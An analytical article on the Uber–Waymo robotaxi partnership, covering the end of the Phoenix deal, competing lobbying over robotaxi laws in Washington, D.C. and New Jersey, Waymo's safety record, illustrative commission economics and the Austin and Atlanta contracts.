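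Two days later Uber published a policy paper, which it had given first to Axios. In it, Uber conceded that robotaxis would displace some drivers and argued for a long transition in which drivers and robotaxis share an app, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). Uber also argued that robotaxi companies stick to dense urban areas because those make the most money, while a hybrid network can serve everyone. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, wrote on LinkedIn that "many of the hard questions are being sidestepped", including those about job losses, safety and access. He admitted the criticism was ironic coming from Uber, which had given little thought to such questions a decade earlier.

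Uber also argued in the paper that human drivers go home when demand falls, while a robotaxi company may leave its cars circling empty. Exame's *Temendo rivais que operam robotaxis, Uber pede lei em defesa dos motoristas* (2026) reported that Uber therefore recommended road charges, management of kerb space and strict standards for how fully companies use their fleets. The concern about congestion is reasonable, but Uber's own drivers also cruise without passengers.

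Uber again cited Oakland as a place that robotaxis neglected, and pointed out that Waymo already had permission to operate there. Electrek doubted that this was fair because, as far as it knew, Waymo was trying to expand across the whole Bay Area, including Oakland, and was still seeking all the approvals. Uber was right that Waymo did not serve Oakland, but it did not show that Waymo was avoiding the city because its residents were poorer, since any company that opens one area at a time will have places it has not reached.

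Later that month Business Insider reported that Uber's executives had been portraying robotaxi-only companies as "less scalable" and "less reliable" than a hybrid network. Electrek repeated the phrases without attributing them to a particular executive, so they may be Business Insider's summary. The ideas go back at least to February, when Khosrowshahi argued that robotaxi companies would struggle to expand beyond cities like San Francisco. Both phrases are about Uber's business model, so "less reliable" means that a rider is less likely to find a free car, however well the cars drive.

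The Phoenix rides ended that month. If the contract had a fixed three-year term, as the dates suggest, it was about to expire regardless of what Uber's executives said. Their criticism may have made Waymo less keen to renew, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The fight over robotaxi laws

The companies' clearest public disagreement was over the law in Washington, D.C., which required robotaxis to have a safety operator behind the wheel. In May 2026, city council member Charles Allen introduced a bill to allow fully driverless testing and commercial service. Waymo backs the bill and Uber opposes it, according to Ride AI, a transport newsletter.

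The bill would limit the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to deter empty cars from circling, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). The tax would fund public transport and retraining for workers. Companies would also have to carry $5 million of insurance and pay a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*.

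Uber argues that the bill would give Waymo a monopoly in practice. The argument has some merit, because Waymo had already driven more than 300,000 miles in the city and can easily afford fees that would keep small companies out. But Uber wants the law to require hybrid networks of human drivers and robotaxis, which would not address the fees. Waymo has no human drivers, so it would have to recruit thousands of them or put its cars on an app that already has them, such as Uber or Lyft.

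Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's US policy team, told a council roundtable in May that the law should guarantee that customers can take "an Uber that's driven by a human", according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Such a law seems unnecessary, since people in San Francisco can order an Uber with a human driver even though Waymo runs its own app there. Waymo made much the same point when it called hybrid-network rules unnecessary, according to HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*.

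Correoso also told the council that one robotaxi displaces roughly four drivers. Uber's own figures give a similar number. In February it reported more than 40 million trips a day and 9.7 million people driving or delivering each month, or about four trips a day per person. An average Waymo makes about 18 trips a day, as many as four or five of those people. The comparison is rough because Uber's figures are worldwide and include deliveries.

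The calculation also assumes that every robotaxi trip replaces a trip with a human driver. Khosrowshahi had told investors that this was wrong, and the first of the five "misconceptions" he listed was that the growth of driverless cars would be zero-sum. He wrote that Uber had more human drivers in Austin and Atlanta than a year earlier and that their average hourly earnings had risen, and he credited the hybrid network for both. But he also wrote that Uber's trips were growing faster in San Francisco than in the rest of the country, although Uber had no robotaxis there and Waymo ran its own service. Uber was telling investors that robotaxis bring in more business for everyone while its lobbyist was telling the council that they put people out of work.

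*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta disputes the more favorable account, saying in August that Waymo's robotaxis were driving down its members' pay. Atlanta has the kind of hybrid network that Uber wants the law to require, so if the union is right, that kind of network doesn't protect drivers' pay. Uber's figures cover average hourly earnings up to the end of 2025. Drivers could have become worse off since then, or could be earning less in total because they get fewer trips.

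Correoso had a stronger argument when he said that robotaxis cannot give older or disabled passengers physical help. At the council's day-long hearing on 13 July, Waymo's policy lead admitted that the company had not found a wheelchair-accessible vehicle that worked with its sensors. But a city could deal with this by requiring accessible vehicles rather than making every robotaxi company run a hybrid network.

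According to Ride AI, Waymo told the council that it doesn't oppose hybrid networks in principle, only laws that impose a single model. On the day of the hearing, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, wrote that the company was ready to invest tens of millions of dollars in the city and hire hundreds of people. The council was unlikely to vote before the autumn, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

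In New Jersey, an Uber lobbyist circulated draft language that would, for three years, require human drivers to complete 85% of the rides on any platform that offered driverless ones. WIRED obtained the documents and published the story in July. eWeek noted that the pending bill does not contain this language, although some accounts make it sound like a bill before the legislature.

Under an 85% rule, a company needs nearly six rides with human drivers for every robotaxi ride. If such a rule covered all of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides, Waymo would have to arrange another 2.8 million a week with human drivers. This would give Waymo a strong reason to put its cars on Uber's app. The limit would barely affect Uber, because robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of its trips. Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority, a think tank, called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company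 bends regulation to its own advantage.

New Jersey's legislators are considering a bill, S1677, that would probably help Waymo against another rival, Tesla. It would require driverless cars to use cameras and two other kinds of sensor. Waymo's cars already have all three, but Tesla's do not. Waymo has objected to another New Jersey proposal, which would require a human driver in every autonomous vehicle for three years. It warned that this could delay its launch in the state until 2028, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5.

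In its defence, Uber argues that compromise is the only way to get robotaxis into cities that don't yet allow them. Harry Hartfield, its director of autonomous-vehicle policy, told Axios in May that "there has not been a new AV law in five years." Bills had stalled in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia. Uber denied to the Financial Times that it was "anti-AV or seeking to slow AV deployment", and told WIRED that it was not targeting any particular company.

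Hartfield's argument is plausible, since legislators in states with strong unions may well accept robotaxis sooner if drivers keep some of the work. But according to Ekonomim's *Uber ve taksi şirketleri Waymo'ya karşı savaş başlattı!*, the New York service workers' union 32BJ, which has sided with Uber in some places, noted that Uber does not defend human drivers in more than 20 states where robotaxis meet less resistance, such as California and Texas. Uber is launching its own robotaxis in some of those states. Manny Pastreich, the union's president, told the Financial Times that pressure from both sides had helped delay robotaxis, which is the opposite of what Uber says it wants.

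Waymo's preferred rules serve its interests too. In February 2026, its representative asked a Senate committee for national standards, which could override stricter state laws and would let Waymo open its own app in more places without bargaining with each state. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to Uber's total, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

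Uber and Waymo spent a much larger sum, more than $15 million, on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026. This total is a poor measure of their lobbying on robotaxis, because an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million of it on a campaign to change insurance law, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026).

### Khosrowshahi's worries and Waymo's safety record

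Khosrowshahi raised safety again on 5 August, five weeks after the end of the Phoenix partnership became public. He told analysts that driverless cars had been "incredible" but that "they've had their fair share of issues", and that companies that moved too fast risked a public backlash (Yildirim, 2026). He also called Waymo a very important partner. His most specific worry was about Washington, where Waymo was waiting for permission to operate. "We can't have AVs blocking the streets of D.C." during a presidential motorcade, he said (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

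Waymo's crash record is better than these remarks might suggest. In May 2026, Mawakana said that Waymo's cars had 13 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (*Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). On that measure, Waymo had passed Khosrowshahi's 2025 standard of being 10 times safer.

A peer-reviewed study that Waymo published in July supports her with a more careful comparison. Crash rates depend heavily on when and where people drive, and people crash two to six times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as at other times. Waymo therefore compared 127 million miles its cars drove with human driving in the same places, on the same days and at the same hours. Its cars crashed less in every time window. Waymo estimated that they had avoided 359 injury crashes, 53% of them overnight, Ride AI reported.

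But injury statistics don't count a car that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and Waymo's record on these things is worse. In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to driverless-car companies about a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with emergency crews. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked fire engines and failed to recognise flares and flashing lights. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". The agency named no company, but TechCrunch had found at least six incidents in which officers had to move Waymos themselves, including one during the response to a mass shooting.

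School buses have been another problem. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo pulled out in front of a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*. Waymos also drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and Uber contacted Waymo about it in December 2025, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026). Uber had a direct interest because customers in Austin had booked Waymos through its app. By late January, the National Transportation Safety Board was investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

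The evidence from a crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, is more favourable to Waymo. A child came out from behind another vehicle, and a Waymo braked hard but hit the child at 6 miles per hour. Patria.cz's *Waymo* reported that Mawakana said the company welcomed the investigation and that, according to its model, an ordinary driver would have reacted more slowly. Her answer is good if the model is right, but it does not apply to the school buses, where the rule is to stop.

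Khosrowshahi therefore had good reason to worry about blocked streets, but Uber may share the blame for one of the worst examples. In May 2026 dozens of Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet with a partner, Avomo. People who spoke to the Financial Times said Uber was responsible for routing the cars there. According to Vimal, they also said that Waymo had complained to Uber about routing and dirty cars in both cities, and that Uber had objected to the financial terms and to losing the cars in bad weather.

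Waymo's executives were slower to criticise Uber in public. When Mawakana did so in a November 2026 interview, she complained about the booking experience. She said Waymo had used partners in the early days because it lacked scale, and that for customers it was "a little bit of a crapshoot" whether a Waymo would come. That had been true of every Uber ride in Phoenix. She also called working with Uber "a really important part of our journey", according to Bloomberg's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

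## What does each company gain and lose when Waymo's cars are booked through Uber?

Uber and Waymo have never published the commercial terms of their partnership, and they did not mention money when they announced in September 2024 that they would extend it to Austin and Atlanta. Uber has since complained of "unsustainable financial terms", according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Waymo explores ending Uber partnership* (2026), but Reuters gave no figures.

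Uber probably keeps a commission, as any aggregator does, but the contract could be more complicated. In Austin and Atlanta, someone has to pay for the depots that Uber runs, and Uber may have promised Waymo a minimum income per car, which would cost Uber money whenever the cars had few riders. Either way, Waymo gives up part of each fare and hopes that Uber will bring enough extra trips, or take on enough of the work, to make up for it.

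### Uber's case

Uber's best argument is that it can keep a robotaxi busy from its first day in a city. Uber had 215 million monthly customers for rides and deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026). A robotaxi company that joins Uber can serve those customers without persuading them to download another app. Uber's CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August that the number of daily trips per robotaxi on Uber is often between the mid-20s and the low 30s. The average Waymo makes about 18 trips a day.

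Human drivers make this easier because they can take the extra trips when demand peaks. Suppose a city needs 100 cars on Friday evening and 40 on Tuesday morning. A company with only robotaxis can buy 100 and leave 60 idle on Tuesday, or buy fewer and turn people away on Friday. On Uber it could buy 40, keep them busy at both times, and leave the other Friday trips to human drivers.

Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits*, compare robotaxis in this arrangement to the "baseload" of an electricity grid, the power stations that run all the time. They work for the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, and Lyft, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, helped fund their paper. Their reasoning about peaks in demand is still sound. They cite Californian data from 2019–20 in which Uber's drivers, who can stick to the busy hours, averaged 15 trips a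 day in four to five hours of work, or more than three trips an hour. A Waymo that makes 18 trips in 24 hours averages less than one an hour.

Uber can also take over fleet operations, as it has in Austin and Atlanta. This saves Waymo from finding depots and hiring people to run them in each new city. But Waymo then has less control over the condition of its cars, as its complaints about dirty ones suggest.

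Truslow and Higgins also give figures for four cities in June 2025, which at first seem to support Uber. The last column shows daily rides per car.

| City | How people booked a Waymo | Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips in its area | Rides per day | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Uber only | 4% | 3,631 | about 100 | 36 |
| Phoenix | Mostly Waymo's app | 6% | 9,240 | 400 | 23 |
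| San Francisco | Waymo's app | 20.5% | 14,448 | about 800 | 18 |
| Los Angeles | Waymo's app | 2.4% | 8,395 | 500 | 17 |

Austin's cars were probably less far ahead than the table shows. The Austin car count dates from May 2025 and the others from August. If Waymo was adding cars everywhere that summer, the table overstates how busy Austin's cars were and understates how busy the other cities' cars were. It is also easier to keep 100 cars busy than 800, because a small fleet can take the most convenient trips and leave the rest to human drivers.

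Still, Waymo won 4% of the trips in its Austin area within about four months of launching there, which suggests that Uber's customers are a real help in a new city. The best evidence against this is San Francisco, where Waymo had won a fifth of the trips in its area without Uber.

Phoenix provides little evidence about the benefits of a hybrid network, although Uber has used it as an example, as have Truslow and Higgins. In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi said that growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the country, but that it was too soon to say whether robotaxis were the cause. Truslow and Higgins wrote that the Phoenix partnership, whose start they misdated to 2025, led to a rapid rise in robotaxis' market share. Uber had only about 3% of Waymo's Phoenix cars, so the partnership can't have contributed much to either result.

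### Waymo's case

On its own app, Waymo keeps the commission and sets the price. Uber set the fares for its Waymo rides in Phoenix, and Quartz reports that Waymo fares in Austin and Atlanta are in line with UberX and Comfort. In San Francisco, where Waymo sets its own prices, it charges slightly more on average than Uber or Lyft, according to Truslow and Higgins. Some customers are evidently willing to pay extra for a driverless car, but Waymo can't collect the extra if Uber matches the fare to UberX.

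Setting prices also lets Waymo manage peaks in demand. Truslow and Higgins found that its San Francisco fares rise more steeply than Uber's and Lyft's during rush hour and are lower than theirs in the early morning. Higher fares bring out more Uber drivers but don't put more Waymo cars on the road. They do bring in more money from the cars Waymo has and shift some customers to quieter times, though those customers may not like it.

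Waymo also keeps the customer relationship when riders book through its own app. Its cars collect driving data whichever app takes the booking, but its own app also tells it who its customers are and how often they ride, and lets it offer them discounts. When the booking comes through Uber, the account belongs to Uber, which can send the same person another company's robotaxi next time. Khosrowshahi said in August that he wanted a "competitive playing field with attractive commercials" among Uber's robotaxi partners. In other words, Uber expects better terms if it can choose among several suppliers, including Waymo.

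Finally, Waymo can guarantee a driverless ride on its own app, which Uber never did in Phoenix. Uber says it offered a dedicated robotaxi option in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo declined, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. If so, Waymo probably wanted something besides the guarantee, which the new option would have partly provided.

Uber customers can also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who may be faster. In Austin in February 2026, Waymo customers waited about 30% longer than customers of Uber's human drivers, and their trips took about 45% longer. Truslow and Higgins took these figures from a note about a road trip by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, so the sample may have been small. But if the difference is real, an Uber customer in a hurry has good reason to decline the Waymo.

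### How many extra trips would make up for the commission?

An example shows what Uber would have to do for Waymo to be no worse off. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from either company. Suppose the fare is $20, each trip costs Waymo $6 in electricity, cleaning, wear and support, and Uber's commission is 20%.

On a direct booking, Waymo keeps $20 − $6 = $14. Through Uber, it also pays a $4 commission and keeps $10. A car on Uber therefore has to make 40% more trips to earn the same amount (14 ÷ 10 = 1.4). The cost of buying the car does not affect the comparison, because Waymo pays it either way.

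For a fare *F*, a cost per trip *c* and a commission rate *k*, a car booked through Uber has to make (*F* − *c*) ÷ (*F*(1 − *k*) − *c*) times as many trips to earn the same profit as on Waymo's app. The table shows the effect of different commission rates, with the fare still at $20 and the cost at $6. The last column assumes the car makes 18 trips a day on Waymo's app.

| Commission | Waymo keeps per Uber trip | Extra trips needed | Trips per day needed on Uber |
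|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12 | 17% | 21 |
| 15% | $11 | 27% | 23 |
| 20% | $10 | 40% | 25 |
| 25% | $9 | 56% | 28 |
| 30% | $8 | 75% | 32 |
| 40% | $6 | 133% | 42 |

The number of extra trips Waymo needs rises faster than the commission because Uber takes its share of the whole fare, while Waymo keeps only what remains after costs. At 20%, Waymo would need about 25 trips a day, the bottom of the range Khosrowshahi gave for robotaxis on Uber. At 30%, it would need 32, near the top. So if his figures are right and the cars would otherwise make 18 trips a day, Uber could be a good deal for Waymo at a moderate commission.

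The other assumptions can matter just as much. If Waymo could charge $22 on its own app for the ride that Uber sells for $20, it would keep $16 on a direct booking and need 60% more trips on Uber, at a 20% commission, to match its direct earnings. If Uber instead paid to run the depots and this cut Waymo's cost per trip by $3, Waymo would keep $13 on each Uber trip and need only 8% more trips.

That second deal would be much worse for Uber, which would collect $4, spend $3 of it on the cars, and have $1 left for customer support, marketing and everything else. A deal of this kind would explain why Uber called the terms unsustainable, although this is only a guess.

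### Why the extra trips are harder to find in Phoenix

In a new city, nearly every trip Uber brings is one Waymo would not otherwise have had, but in Phoenix, Waymo already had tens of thousands of monthly customers before the Uber rides began. Some riders who accepted a Waymo on Uber would presumably have booked one directly at some point, so Waymo paid a commission on trips it could have had without Uber.

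A busy car also has less spare time to fill. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed Waymo's reports to California's regulator, which cover about 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025, all booked through Waymo's own app. Cars waited an average of 28.6 minutes between trips over the whole period, but about 18 minutes by the end of 2025.

If a typical trip takes 20 minutes, a car that waits 28.6 minutes between trips can make 40% more trips in the same hours on the road by cutting the wait to about 15 minutes. A car that already waits only 18 minutes would have to cut the wait to about 7 for the same gain, and that time may have to include the drive to the next customer. Uber's extra customers therefore help Waymo most when its service is new, and less as Waymo's own app keeps the cars busier.

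Abdelhalim found a similar pattern in the miles the cars drove. In the first month, they had a passenger on board for only 36% of their miles. That share rose as the service grew, but it has stayed at 55–57% since mid-2025. At the end of 2025, the average car still drove about 2.8 empty miles per trip, down from 5.1. Earlier research that Abdelhalim cites estimated that conventional ride-hailing cars also drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so neither side has a clear advantage on this measure.

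Waymo's Phoenix cars each gave about 23 rides a day in mid-2025, more than its California cars. On the illustrative numbers above, a dedicated car would have needed about 32 trips a day on Uber to earn Waymo as much. At that rate, thirteen cars would have made about 390,000 trips by the time the programme ended, but the likely total was 200,000 to 300,000. The cars on Uber therefore probably earned Waymo less per car than its other Phoenix cars did.

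Whether Waymo lost money by lending the 13 cars to Uber depends on what they would have added to Waymo's own service. If Waymo had more cars than it needed, another 13 would mostly have taken trips from the rest of its fleet, so even a modest number of Uber trips was a gain. If it was short of cars, each one set aside for Uber meant turning away customers who would have paid the full fare to Waymo. Waymo hasn't published anything that would show which was true, and the answer could easily have changed between 2023 and 2026.

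### Why a dozen cars is an awkward number

A dozen cars can't cover a large area well, because the nearest free one is usually far away. If free cars are scattered at random, the average distance from a customer to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per free car. This is half the width of the square each car would cover if the area were divided equally among them.

Waymo's Phoenix service area was more than 225 square miles when the Uber rides began, and it has grown since. For an area of 315 square miles, the formula gives these distances:

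| Free cars | Average distance to the nearest one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 miles |
| 13 | 2.5 miles |
| 20 | 2.0 miles |
| 100 | 0.9 miles |

Over 225 square miles, each distance would be about 15% shorter. Uber would have needed four times as many free cars to halve the distances. Five free cars is a reasonable guess for a fleet of 13 at a busy time, when most would be carrying someone or charging.

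These are straight-line distances. The drive is about 27% longer on average on a grid of streets like the one that covers most of Phoenix. With five free cars, the nearest Waymo would drive about 5 miles to reach the customer, which takes 12 minutes at 25 miles an hour. With 100 free cars, it would take less than 3 minutes.

Cars and customers both cluster in busy places, so actual distances were probably shorter than this. Uber could also offer a Waymo only to people near it and send everyone else a human driver, which a robotaxi-only app can't do. The more people request rides, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to a free Waymo. This would explain how so few cars could have made a normal number of trips. The small fleet was mainly a problem for customers who wanted a driverless car, because most of them were too far from one.

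It was also a poor use of both companies' time. They had to connect their software, train support staff and handle complaints however many cars there were, so with few cars the cost per trip was high. On the illustrative terms above, Waymo would have paid Uber $800,000 in commission on 200,000 trips over more than two and a half years, a small price for introducing Uber's customers to its cars. That amount was unlikely to worry either company much, but it would not have given either a strong reason to renew.

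### Research on mixing human drivers and robotaxis

Economists have used mathematical models to study what each company has an incentive to do in these arrangements. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a market with uncertain demand, a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of human drivers. Matching becomes more efficient as a platform grows, because customers and cars are closer together. The paper compares four markets, which differ in whether robotaxis and human drivers share a platform and whether robotaxi suppliers compete or one has a monopoly.

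Cheaper robotaxis can make rides more expensive in this model. Prices end up higher than they would be without robotaxis if a monopoly supplier runs its robotaxis on a separate platform and the number of human drivers responds strongly enough to pay. Truslow and Higgins explain that the separate platform takes customers away from human drivers, some drivers leave, and prices rise. Only a shared platform guarantees lower prices under all the conditions that Lian and van Ryzin considered. Competition between robotaxi suppliers lowers prices further in every case.

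This supports Uber's claim that hybrid networks are good for customers. But it doesn't give Waymo a reason to join one, since a company with most of the robotaxis might welcome higher prices. It also doesn't show that Waymo's app has raised prices in Phoenix. Waymo had only 6% of ride-hailing trips in its service area there in mid-2025, and its fares in San Francisco are only slightly above Uber's.

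Freund, Lobel and Zhao, in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, studied the conflict between a platform and a robotaxi supplier more directly. They compare an open platform like Uber, where the supplier and human drivers bring their own cars, with a robotaxi-only platform run by the supplier, a platform that leases robotaxis, and a single company that does everything.

They found that robotaxis risk being underused in every arrangement except the robotaxi-only one. The platform needs human drivers for the peaks, and drivers will leave if they get too few trips, so it has a reason to give them trips that a robotaxi could have taken. This weakens Uber's argument that a hybrid network keeps robotaxis busy.

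When the platform and the supplier are separate companies, the losses relative to a single company that does everything can grow without limit. A contract that commits the platform to using the robotaxis a certain amount solves this, and makes the open platform more efficient than either the robotaxi-only platform or the leasing one. The model therefore supports a partnership like Uber and Waymo's only if the contract includes this commitment, and neither company has said whether theirs does.

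*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) assumes that the platform uses all the human drivers at a location before it sends a robotaxi. Under this rule, a platform can still make the most profit by using both, for some levels of robotaxi cost. Waymo seems unlikely to accept this rule, though, because its cars would get only the leftover trips.

There is little sign that Uber has held Waymo's cars back so far. The Austin cars were very busy in 2025, and the dozen cars in Phoenix were too few to threaten drivers' income. The conflict that Freund, Lobel and Zhao describe would matter more with thousands of robotaxis on Uber, when each extra trip for a Waymo could mean one fewer for a driver Uber wanted to keep.

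### Who makes money from the rides?

Robotaxi rides earn Uber less than rides with human drivers. According to Asianet Newsable, Khosrowshahi acknowledged this to CNBC in November 2026 and said he expected the two to become equally profitable, but that it was "certainly going to take time". A year earlier he had told analysts that robotaxis were "not profitable today" and probably would not be for a few years. He compared them to Uber's other new products, which also lost money until they had enough cars and customers.

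He was talking about all of Uber's robotaxi partners, so his remarks don't show what Uber earns from a Waymo ride. They suggest Uber does more than collect a commission, because a platform that took 20% of the fare and had few other costs should make money on each trip. The depots are one likely expense, and Uber is also spending heavily to help other robotaxi companies get started.

Uber has little room to absorb such costs. Its adjusted operating profit was a record 3.9% of customers' total spending in the third quarter of 2026, or 78 cents on a $20 purchase, according to Uber (2026). The margin on rides alone was 7.6% in the second quarter, or about $1.52 on a $20 fare if Uber also measured it as a share of customers' spending. An extra $2 in depot costs per ride would turn that profit into a loss.

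Waymo's finances are harder to see because Alphabet reports them with those of other businesses as Other Bets. This group lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026). Infobae attributed $372 million of revenue to Waymo, but that is more likely the whole group's revenue, since it would mean about $57 a ride at 500,000 rides a week.

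With losses on this scale, the $14 Waymo keeps in the example is not profit. Waymo still has to pay for its cars, software and expansion into new cities. Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at Mobility Global, told Observer that robotaxi companies have not yet proved that running a fleet costs less than paying a driver. Until they do, Waymo will find it hard to give Uber a fifth of its fares, though Uber will find it just as hard to accept less.

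## Why did the partnership continue in Austin and Atlanta, and for how long?

Waymo's cars stayed on Uber in Austin and Atlanta because a separate contract covers those cities until May 2028, and because Waymo can't yet take bookings there itself. It plans to open its own app in both cities in January 2028. For about four months after that, people there should be able to book a Waymo through either company, as they could in Phoenix.

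### How the deals differ from Phoenix

Uber and Waymo announced the Austin and Atlanta deals together in September 2024. Waymo was giving more than 100,000 rides a week in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, but had not yet opened to the public in Austin or Atlanta. In Austin, it was already driving its own employees. It planned to let a small number of early riders there book through Waymo One, then move the whole service to Uber's app, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo's app could therefore handle bookings in Austin before Uber's customers took their first ride. People in Austin can't use Waymo's app today because of the contract, not a technical problem.

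Waymo agreed to the deal even though it had a working app of its own. ABC News' *Uber to dispatch Waymo's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta next year* took the deal as a sign that Waymo wanted to enter new cities faster. Waymo had carried passengers in Phoenix for six years before Uber's customers could ride in its cars, so it already had depots, staff and regular customers there. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber could provide all three from the start.

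Uber also took on much more of the work. It dispatches the cars and is responsible for their upkeep, while Waymo remains responsible for the self-driving system, roadside assistance and some customer support. In Austin, Uber's partner Avomo cleans, maintains, inspects and charges the cars and runs the depots, according to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*.

| | Phoenix | Austin | Atlanta |
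|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Rides on Uber began | 26 October 2023 | 4 March 2025 | 24 June 2025 |
| Service area at the start | More than 225 square miles | 37 square miles | 65 square miles |
| Waymos on Uber | Just over a dozen | About 100 in May 2025 | Several dozen at launch |
| Booking on Waymo's own app | Yes | Planned for January 2028 | Planned for January 2028 |
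| Who dispatches the cars | Waymo | Uber | Uber |
| Who cleans and repairs them | Almost certainly Waymo | Uber, through Avomo | Uber, with Avomo |
| End of the Uber contract | May 2026 | May 2028 | May 2028 |

Uber (2025) gives the starting area for Austin, and Reuters' *Uber, Waymo launch autonomous ride-hailing service in Atlanta* (2025) gives the one for Atlanta. Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city* gives the size of the first Atlanta fleet. By mid-2026, Uber said it had hundreds of Waymos across the two cities.

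Austin had far more cars per square mile than Phoenix. Its 100 cars covered 37 square miles, or one car for every 0.37 square miles, compared with one for every 17 in Phoenix. If the same share of cars was free in both places, and they were spread out at random, the nearest free car was about seven times closer to a customer in Austin. In June 2025 Austin's Waymos gave about 3,600 rides a day. At that rate they would give 200,000 rides in eight weeks, roughly as many as Phoenix's dedicated cars gave in two and a half years.

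Ordering a ride in Austin and Atlanta works much as it did in Phoenix, and Waymo warned customers that it could not guarantee one of its cars every time. Even in Austin, Waymos made only about 4% of all ride-hailing trips in the area they served in mid-2025, so most people who ordered an Uber still got a human driver.

### Why the Phoenix ending did not affect them

The Phoenix rides ended when the agreement for that city expired, but the agreement for Austin and Atlanta had two more years to run, as Vimal reported. The Phoenix expiry did not oblige either company to change anything in Austin or Atlanta.

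Waymo also had much less to lose in Phoenix. It could return a dozen cars to its own service there and have them carrying passengers the same day. If it had taken its cars off Uber in Austin in May 2026, they would have had no customers, because Waymo could not open its own app in the city for another 20 months. Moving the cars elsewhere would have meant abandoning Austin and Atlanta, which it had only recently entered. Tesla had begun limited trials of its own robotaxis in Austin in June 2025.

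The number of cars also mattered. "Hundreds" means at least 200 cars, which would be 5% of the roughly 4,000 that Waymo had in mid-2026, compared with about 0.3% for the Phoenix cars.

None of this shows that the companies were happy with the arrangement in Austin and Atlanta, since a company may honor a contract it would not sign again. Within a month of the Phoenix news, there was good evidence that Waymo wanted different terms.

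### The July report

On 24 July 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Waymo had discussed internally whether to leave its agreements with Uber. One source said the companies were "pursuing diverging objectives", according to Vimal.

In response, an Uber spokesperson said Waymo had given notice that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", Transport Topics reported. Waymo's current fleet would stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out. This is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because Uber gave it on the record and the news was bad for Uber. But it only shows that Waymo meant to start selling rides itself, which is a smaller step than leaving Uber.

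January 2028 is also when the contract first allows Waymo to operate in the two cities on its own, according to Vimal. Waymo therefore seems to have chosen the earliest date it could. It had already been expanding without Uber for a year. Between the Atlanta launch and July 2026, it opened its own app in six more cities and announced no new ones with Uber.

Uber's statement did not include the date of Waymo's notice. If Waymo sent it before the last Phoenix rides in May, it may have decided about all three cities together. The Phoenix contract may simply have run out first if the notice came later. Both sequences are consistent with the companies' public statements.

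Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.9% that day, to $65.56. They closed down more than 4%, at their lowest level in over a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). Investors learned about the notice and the talk of a complete exit on the same day, so the fall doesn't show which worried them more. Mark Giarelli, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, later cut his estimate of the shares' value from $85 to $76. He cited growing competition from Waymo, especially in cities where Uber can charge high prices, according to The Business Times' *Uber’s robotaxi ambition to face scrutiny as shares languish*.

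According to the reports, Uber also complained that Waymo's deployment in Austin and Atlanta was limited. A month earlier, Uber had used almost the same word for Phoenix but had called that limit intentional.

Uber also thought Waymo had not been open enough about safety incidents. It said it had learned from the news media, not from Waymo, that Waymos had passed stopped school buses in Austin. It was also unhappy that the cars had driven into flooded roads despite a software recall, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. The complaints are reasonable if accurate, because the people in those cars were Uber's customers.

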